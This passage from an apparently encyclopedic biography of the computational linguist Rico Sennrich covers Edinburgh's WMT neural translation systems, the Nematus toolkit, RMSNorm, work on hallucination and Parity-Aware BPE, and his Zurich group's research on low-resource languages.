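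The online workers rated meaning and fluency separately. Edinburgh's Russian–English system ranked first of ten for fluency but sixth for conveying the meaning. This fits the weakness that the right-to-left models were meant to correct, and Edinburgh did not use those models in its Russian systems.

In the English–German ranking, the neural system came first, Edinburgh's syntax-based system came third, and its phrase-based system was in the last of seven clusters. These results also settled the question that had led Sennrich to change methods in 2015. In June 2016, before the conference, he had presented recent advances in neural translation at Google and Apple on consecutive days.

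### Nematus

Edinburgh built the software for its 2016 entry from dl4mt-tutorial, New York University's teaching code. The team chose this code because it was compact, easy to extend and produced good translations. They added functions such as ensembles and dropout, then released the software as an open-source toolkit called Nematus, a name derived from "neural machine translation".

*Nematus* (Sennrich, Firat and colleagues, 2017) describes the toolkit. Seven of the eleven authors worked in Edinburgh: Sennrich, Birch, Haddow, Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt, Antonio Valerio Miceli Barone, Jozef Mokry and Maria Nadejde. The others were Orhan Firat of Middle East Technical University, Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, Julian Hitschler of Heidelberg and Samuel Läubli of Zurich. Cho had also co-written the paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues that introduced the attentional encoder-decoder.

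In Nematus, the encoder reads the source sentence in both directions and stores a vector hᵢ for each position i. The decoder keeps a state s, a vector that carries information from one output symbol to the next. It updates this state with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which compute a proposal for the new state and mix it with the old one:

new state = (1 − z) ⊙ proposal + z ⊙ old state.

The gate z holds a number between 0 and 1 for each element of the state, and ⊙ stands for multiplication element by element. Where z is close to 1, the old value survives almost unchanged. To produce the symbol yⱼ, the decoder goes through four steps:

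1. A first GRU takes in the previous symbol: s′ⱼ = GRU₁(yⱼ₋₁, sⱼ₋₁).
2. The attention mechanism scores each source position, eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(U s′ⱼ + W hᵢ), and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ). The weighted average of the source vectors is cⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ hᵢ.
3. A second GRU takes in this average: sⱼ = GRU₂(s′ⱼ, cⱼ).
4. An output layer computes a probability for every symbol in the vocabulary from sⱼ, yⱼ₋₁ and cⱼ.

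The network learns the vector v and the matrices U and W. As an invented example, suppose the source is *Hallo Welt* and the two words receive scores of 0 and 2. Their weights are then 1 / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.12 and e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 0.88, so the next output symbol depends mostly on *Welt*.

Sennrich and his co-authors call the phases "look", "update" and "generate". In Bahdanau's design, the last two are the other way round.

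| Phase | Bahdanau and colleagues | Nematus |
|---|---|---|
| First | Look: cⱼ from sⱼ₋₁ | Look: cⱼ from sⱼ₋₁ and yⱼ₋₁ |
| Second | Generate: yⱼ from sⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁ and cⱼ | Update: sⱼ from sⱼ₋₁, yⱼ₋₁ and cⱼ |
| Third | Update: sⱼ from sⱼ₋₁, yⱼ and cⱼ | Generate: yⱼ from sⱼ, yⱼ₋₁ and cⱼ |

Bahdanau's decoder updates its state after choosing a symbol, so the state already contains that symbol when the next step begins. Nematus chooses the symbol last, so its first GRU has to add the previous symbol to the state before the decoder looks at the source. By the time Nematus generates a symbol, its state already includes the relevant source words. "Nematus: a Toolkit for Neural Machine Translation" justifies the change on the grounds that it makes the decoder much simpler to program. The paper does not test the new order separately, so the competition results are evidence for the toolkit as a whole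 and not for this detail.

One of the added functions, based on the idea of Sennrich's 2009 thesis, lets Nematus read several features for each source word, such as the word itself and its grammatical role. Nematus gives each feature its own vector and joins the vectors. The network can therefore learn about a grammatical role from all the words that have it, and rare combinations of features cause fewer problems than in the statistical system.

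The developers of Nematus report that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trade marks, used the toolkit to train translation systems for everyday operation, citing WIPO's October 2016 announcement of a tool for patent documents. Edinburgh published its trained models for the eight WMT directions, and other groups in QT21 included its English–Latvian models in a combined system the following year. Franck Burlot and François Yvon independently analysed how well Edinburgh's 2017 systems for Czech and Latvian handled word forms.

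### The 2017 entry

For WMT 2017, Edinburgh entered 12 translation directions, to and from English, for Chinese, Czech, German, Latvian, Russian and Turkish. The system description, *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017), was written by Sennrich, Birch, Anna Currey, Ulrich Germann, Haddow, Kenneth Heafield, Miceli Barone and Philip Williams, who had earlier built the syntax-based systems. They again tested the additions one at a time.

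| German–English system | BLEU, 2016 test set | BLEU, 2017 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Single model from 2016 | 36.2 | 31.1 |
| New baseline | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| + layer normalisation | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| + deeper network | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| + ensemble from one training run | 39.7 | 33.8 |
| Ensemble of separately trained models instead | 40.7 | 34.4 |
| + right-to-left reranking | 41.0 | 35.1 |

Layer normalisation rescales the values inside each layer of a network to a common mean and spread, which made training faster. The deeper networks used more GRUs per word. One of the two designs, deep transition, had four in the encoder and eight in the decoder, up from one and two. The first two in the decoder worked as in the original Nematus, and the other six transformed the state further without taking new input. A single deep model scored one point higher on the 2016 texts than the complete 2016 entry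 with its ensembles and reranking.

The additions did not help everywhere. Layer normalisation lowered the Turkish–English score from 19.7 to 18.8, and the deeper network lowered the Latvian–English score from 17.0 to 16.6. Reranking helped less than in 2016, which the team attributed to better single models. For Latvian, the older phrase-based systems produced better back-translations than the first neural ones, so the team used the phrase-based back-translations.

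Deeper networks need more memory, so the team split rare subword units into smaller ones to fit each network on a single graphics card. This cut the English vocabulary of the German systems from 80,581 symbols to 51,092 and made the texts only 0.2% longer.

The team also took part in a biomedical task, where it applied domain adaptation, the topic of Sennrich's dissertation, to neural models. There was little suitable text in the target languages, so the team collected English pages from the Scottish health service NHS 24 and the medical research network Cochrane, machine-translated them, and used the results to find similar sentences in a huge web collection. It then back-translated those sentences into English for training. This raised a single model's English–Polish score on Cochrane texts from 22.8 to 27.2. For Romanian the results were mixed, and an ensemble's score on NHS 24 texts fell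 from 27.9 to 26.0.

By their own count, which excludes the commercial online systems, Sennrich and his co-authors tied for first place among the constrained systems in 11 of the 12 news directions, all except English–German. Systems could tie despite considerable differences. The Russian–English entry still tied for first after a processing error reduced its BLEU score from 34.6 to 30.8.

### What came after

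In the same year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which soon replaced recurrent networks. A GRU processes a sentence one word at a time, and Edinburgh's deeper networks had made each step longer. The transformer connects all positions in a sentence directly through attention and can process them in parallel during training.

New toolkits replaced Nematus as well. Junczys-Dowmunt, a co-author of Nematus, led the development of Marian, one of the most important of them. Marian grew out of AmuNMT, a faster C++ decoder that Edinburgh had already used for some of its 2016 systems.

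Large language models then overtook specialised translation networks. In the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) wrote that the era of these models had arrived, but that translation was "not solved yet". In the 2025 human evaluation, Google's Gemini 2.5 won the most translation directions, and conventional online translation engines ranked below the language models.

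The meaning of "constrained" has changed accordingly. In 2016 it described systems trained on the data that the organisers supplied. Under WMT's rules (2026), participants may use any data and start from an existing language model, provided the final system has fewer than 20 billion parameters and they release it for others to build on. The organisers recommend starting from Hunyuan, a model from the Chinese company Tencent that was the best constrained system of 2025.

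The 2026 competition covered 23 translation directions. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one team's automatic assessment of the entries, which consistently ranked large general-purpose models such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. This is weaker evidence than the official human evaluation because the assessment relied on a language model, which may be biased toward certain styles of translation.

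One 2026 entry still resembles Edinburgh's reranking. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models produce a series of candidate translations for each passage and compare them in pairs. The candidate with the most votes became the final translation.

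## Lecturer in Edinburgh and professor in Zurich: appointments, students and research since 2017

In 2017 Sennrich became a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, a post equivalent to assistant professor. That year he also returned to Zurich as a part-time researcher, and he held posts at both universities for the next five years.

### Appointments

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | Lecturer, Edinburgh |
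| 2017–2019 | Part-time researcher, Zurich |
| 2019–2025 | SNSF Professor, Zurich |
| August 2025 – January 2026 | Assistant professor, Zurich |
| Since February 2026 | Associate professor, Zurich |

The part-time post belonged to CoNTra, short for "Rich Context in Neural Machine Translation", a project by Martin Volk, Annette Rios and Sennrich. The trade news site Slator put the project's funding at 0.46 million Swiss francs over three years. Sennrich moved to Zurich in 2019 but remained a lecturer in Edinburgh until 2022, and he is now an honorary fellow there.

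The Zurich university board appointed him associate professor on 26 August 2024, almost a year and a half before the post began, according to the University of Zurich's *Rico Sennrich appointed Associate Professor*. He held the assistant professorship for the last six months of that period. Older copies of his web pages still list him as SNSF Professor or Assistant Professor.

Sennrich heads the Text Technology group at the University of Zurich's computational linguistics department. He has also taught in the Department of Informatics since spring 2026, according to the university's announcement *Rico Sennrich takes over dual Professorship*. His subjects there include machine translation and the interpretability of language models.

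### The SNSF Professorship

An SNSF Professorship was a fixed-term post that gave a younger researcher enough money to build a team. The grant paid the professor's salary, research costs including the team's salaries, and part of the infrastructure. It ran for four years and averaged 1.48 million francs, according to the University of Zurich's *Nine new externally funded professorships for UZH*. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *SNSF professorships for 39 outstanding young researchers* gives a figure of 14.5 million francs a year, which must be the total for all 39 professors, since it works out at about 1.49 million each over four years. Sennrich's own grant may have differed from the average.

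He won the SNSF professorship in the scheme's final round. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Last call for the SNSF Professorships* (2018) records 299 applications in spring 2017. The foundation invited 74 candidates to submit a detailed proposal, heard 69 of them in January 2018 and chose 39, about one applicant in eight. Around 80% of all the scheme's grantees have gone on to a professorship, most of them with tenure.

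The project's title was "Multi-Task Learning with Multilingual Resources for Better Natural Language Understanding", or MUTAMUR. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF, 2019) classified it under German and English studies. Neural models need a lot of training data for each task, and most languages have little. The project addressed this with multi-task learning, which trains one model on several related tasks so that what it learns from one can help with another. It applied the same idea across languages and to speech and sign language. The University of Zurich credits the project with more than 40 publications, and in 2022 the SNSF extended the professorship by two years.

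### Students and colleagues

Three researchers completed doctorates in Edinburgh under Sennrich and Ivan Titov. *Towards Efficient Universal Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, 2023) summarises Biao Zhang's thesis on making translation networks faster and extending them to many languages and to speech. Zhang received the 2022 Best Thesis Award of the European Association for Machine Translation for the thesis and went on to Google DeepMind.

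Elena Voita studied what neural models learn and worked as a research scientist at Meta from 2022 to 2024. Her doctorate is from Edinburgh, although Facebook Research listed her in 2020 as a student at the University of Amsterdam, with the same two supervisors. Denis Emelin, who began in 2018 and finished in 2024, showed that translation networks rely on shallow rules of thumb to decide what an ambiguous word means. In 2023 he did a remote internship with Sennrich in Zurich, on training language models in a way inspired by how the human brain anticipates words.

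Duygu Ataman and Farhad Nooralahzadeh were postdocs in the SNSF project in Zurich. Other researchers there have also worked closely with Sennrich. Jannis Vamvas manages the group's project on Romansh, Sina Ahmadi used to be on its team, and Chantal Amrhein, Mathias Müller and Michelle Wastl have published with him. However, a shared project or paper is not evidence that he supervised their doctorates.

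### Testing the claim of human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their Chinese–English system had reached "human parity" on news texts from WMT. Bilingual crowd workers had rated its output about as highly as professional translations, but they had judged each sentence in isolation.

*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) describes a new comparison of the same translations. This time the judges were professional translators, who saw a human and a machine version side by side and could prefer either or call a tie. Each translator judged both single sentences and whole documents, but never the same text in both ways. They rated adequacy, which is how well a translation conveys the content of the Chinese source, and fluency, for which they saw only the English. Each row of the table is based on about 200 judgements.

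| Judged on | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When judging the adequacy of single sentences, the translators slightly preferred the machine translation, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so they did not contradict Microsoft on this point. With whole documents, they preferred the human translation, and the difference was statistically significant. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence. For example, if a system translates the name of an app differently each time, every sentence may look fine alone, but a reader of the article will think there are several apps.

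The experiment covered one system and one language pair, so it could not show how good machine translation was in general. Microsoft's 2018 system is long obsolete, but the experiment made a lasting contribution to the way researchers test systems. In 2019, the WMT organisers began having judges rate sentences in the context of their documents.

Sennrich has kept working on both machine translation and its evaluation. He, Amrhein, Birch and others built a collection of translations with 68 types of error in 146 language pairs to test the automatic metrics often used in place of human judges. They ran 47 metrics on it and found that most ignore the source sentence, which makes it hard to detect fluent mistranslations. In 2025, Hanxu Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich proposed translating documents by giving a language model the whole source text first, then having it translate segment by segment in the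 same conversation. On several automatic metrics, this worked better than translating each segment separately or translating the whole document at once, where models tend to leave things out.

### RMSNorm

The work with the widest use after byte-pair encoding is probably a simplification of layer normalisation, the technique that had sped up training in Edinburgh's 2017 WMT systems. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) starts from the standard formula. For the n values a₁ … aₙ in a layer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, layer normalisation computes

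yᵢ = gᵢ (aᵢ − μ) / σ,

where gᵢ is a scaling factor that the network learns. It thus does two things: it centres the values on zero and brings them to a common scale. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that only the scaling mattered. Their version, RMSNorm, leaves out the mean:

yᵢ = gᵢ aᵢ / RMS(a), where RMS(a) = √((a₁² + … + aₙ²) / n).

In a layer with two values, 1 and 7, and scaling factors of 1, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so layer normalisation gives −1 and 1. The root mean square is √((1 + 49) / 2) = 5, so RMSNorm gives 0.2 and 1.4. Multiplying both values by ten changes neither result, and this property keeps training stable. If both values increase by 1 instead, layer normalisation still gives −1 and 1, but RMSNorm gives about 0.34 and 1.37.

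To find out whether this difference does any harm, Zhang and Sennrich trained translation networks with both methods, using Nematus for the recurrent ones. These are their English–German results on a 2014 test set, now historical as translation scores:

| Network | Normalisation | BLEU | Seconds per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | none | 21.7 | 399 |
| Recurrent | layer normalisation | 22.6 | 665 |
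| Recurrent | RMSNorm | 22.4 | 501 |
| Transformer | layer normalisation | 26.6 | 248 |
| Transformer | RMSNorm | 26.8 | 231 |

Translation quality was practically the same. Each training step was 25% faster than with layer normalisation for the recurrent network, but only 7% faster for the transformer. Across all the experiments, including those on image tasks, the time saved ranged from 7% to 64%, depending on the network and the software.

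Even a seven per cent reduction in running time matters, because a large language model normalises its values at every layer for every token. The simpler formula does not reduce quality. Meta adopted RMSNorm for its Llama models in 2023, and the Chinese model families Qwen and DeepSeek also use it.

### Hallucination

Neural translation systems sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. This is especially common when the text comes from a different domain than the training data. Sennrich's dissertation had dealt with the same mismatch in statistical systems, where the typical error was a wrong word, such as "floor" for *Wort*.

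*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) looks for a cause of hallucination in the way networks are trained. During standard training, the decoder predicts each word of a human translation given the correct words before it. In use, the preceding words are those it has generated itself. This mismatch is known as exposure bias, and it means that the decoder has not been trained to recover from its own mistakes. If the first few words are wrong, it may continue them into a plausible sentence while relying less and less on the source.

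Chaojun Wang and Sennrich tested this explanation by changing the training. Minimum risk training has the network generate several translations of each sentence, and compares each with the human reference. It then minimises the expected error

R = Σ q(y) Δ(y),

where Δ(y) is the error of translation y and q(y) is its probability among the generated candidates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hallucinated candidate has an error of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6, and a decent one has an error of 0.2 and a probability of 0.4. The expected error is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, it falls to 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. Because the candidates are the network's own output, the network now learns from the kind of text it will see in use.

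In one experiment they trained German–English networks on medical texts and tested them on law, software, the Koran and film subtitles. In another they trained German–Romansh networks on legal texts and tested them on blogs. Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations on the unfamiliar texts, even where it helped little on familiar ones. Earlier studies had measured its value mainly on familiar texts and so could have missed this benefit.

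It did not eliminate hallucinations, and Wang and Sennrich concluded only that exposure bias was partly to blame. They also linked exposure bias to the old puzzle of why a more thorough search for the most probable translation can make a neural system's output worse. A thorough search is more likely to find a hallucination to which the network wrongly gives a high probability.

In 2024 Sennrich, Vamvas and Alireza Mohammadshahi presented a way to reduce hallucinations in translation models without expensive retraining. It looks for a translation that is probable given the real source sentence but improbable given a random other one. Hallucinations tend to fail this test because they hardly depend on the source. A related method penalises translations that would be just as probable if the model had been told to write in the wrong language. On two multilingual models and 57 translation directions,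 the methods cut the number of extremely bad translations by 67% to 83% on average. The team identified these translations by an automatic score for overlapping letter sequences, so the figures measure hallucination only indirectly.

### Parity-Aware BPE

Sennrich had not foreseen in 2015 that some languages would need more tokens than others for the same content. This disparity stems partly from BPE itself. BPE always merges the most frequent pair first, so a training text that is mostly English produces mostly English merges, and text in other languages is split into smaller pieces.

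*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2026), of which Sennrich is the last author, changes how the algorithm chooses each merge:

1. Measure how many tokens each language currently needs for the same content, using a set of sentences translated into all of them.
2. Pick the language that is worst off.
3. Find the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in that language's training text.
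4. Merge this pair wherever it occurs, in any language, and start again.

Suppose, to invent an example, that the same hundred sentences take 2,000 tokens in English, 2,600 in German and 4,200 in Kurdish. Ordinary BPE might merge another English pair next. The new version merges the most frequent Kurdish pair, and keeps merging Kurdish pairs until another language needs more tokens. The result is still an ordinary list of merges, so the software that splits new text does not have to change.

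Every merge for Kurdish takes a place in the vocabulary that could have gone to an English merge. But once a vocabulary is large, another English merge produces a rare word and saves few tokens. This helps explain why token counts became more equal across languages with hardly any loss in overall compression. Language models trained with the new tokens also did about as well on standard tasks as those trained with ordinary BPE. The method doesn't help speakers who use an existing model, because a model's vocabulary is fixed before training.

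The paper won a SAC Highlight Award, given by the conference's senior area chairs, at ACL's July 2026 meeting in San Diego, according to the University of Zurich's *3 awards for our department at ACL2026* (2026).

### Romansh, Middle Eastern languages and Swiss documents

Much of the group's recent work is on languages with little data. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, has five regional written varieties (Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter and Vallader) and a common standard, Rumantsch Grischun. Existing translation systems concentrated on the standard. Sennrich's group is working with the language organisation Lia Rumantscha and the broadcaster RTR to extend these systems to the regional varieties, as the University of Zurich's *Machine Translation for Romansh Idioms* describes.

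The group first needed data, so it collected parallel texts from schoolbooks that exist in several varieties and had human translators translate a standard WMT test set into all six. When it tested existing systems and language models in 2025, translation from Romansh into German worked fairly well, but translation into Romansh was still difficult. This imbalance is convenient for back-translation, because training a German–Romansh system that way requires machine translation from Romansh into German, the easier direction.

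The group also had Apertus, an open Swiss language model, translate more than 1,000 texts in the six varieties. The newspaper Blick reported in September 2025 that the model did better than other open models such as Llama and GPT-OSS but much worse than human translators.

Ahmadi and Sennrich led a similar effort for eight Middle Eastern language varieties that had no parallel corpora. Volunteers contributed over 36,000 translated sentences to the corpus, PARME. The PARME paper received an outstanding paper award from ACL in 2025, according to the University of Zurich. The corpus is far smaller than the 4.2 million sentence pairs used to train the 2016 German systems, and one of its size is useful mainly for testing and for adapting models already trained on other languages.

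Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich have also studied documents that exist in several languages. One of their methods guesses which of two texts is the original. It computes how probable each text is as a translation of the other and takes the more probable one to be the translation, since translators tend to simplify. For whole documents in widely used languages, it was right in 82% to 96% of cases with machine translations but only 60% to 81% with human ones. The group mentions plagiarism and forgery cases as possible uses, but the method makes too many errors on human translations to serve as proof on its own.

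Their SwissGov-RSD benchmark, which won another of the 2026 SAC Highlight Awards, tests whether a model can find differences in meaning between related documents. It consists of 224 Swiss government documents that pair English with German, French or Italian. Human annotators marked the words whose content has no equivalent in the other version. Language models and smaller specialised models did much worse on these documents than on earlier tests with single sentences or artificial differences.
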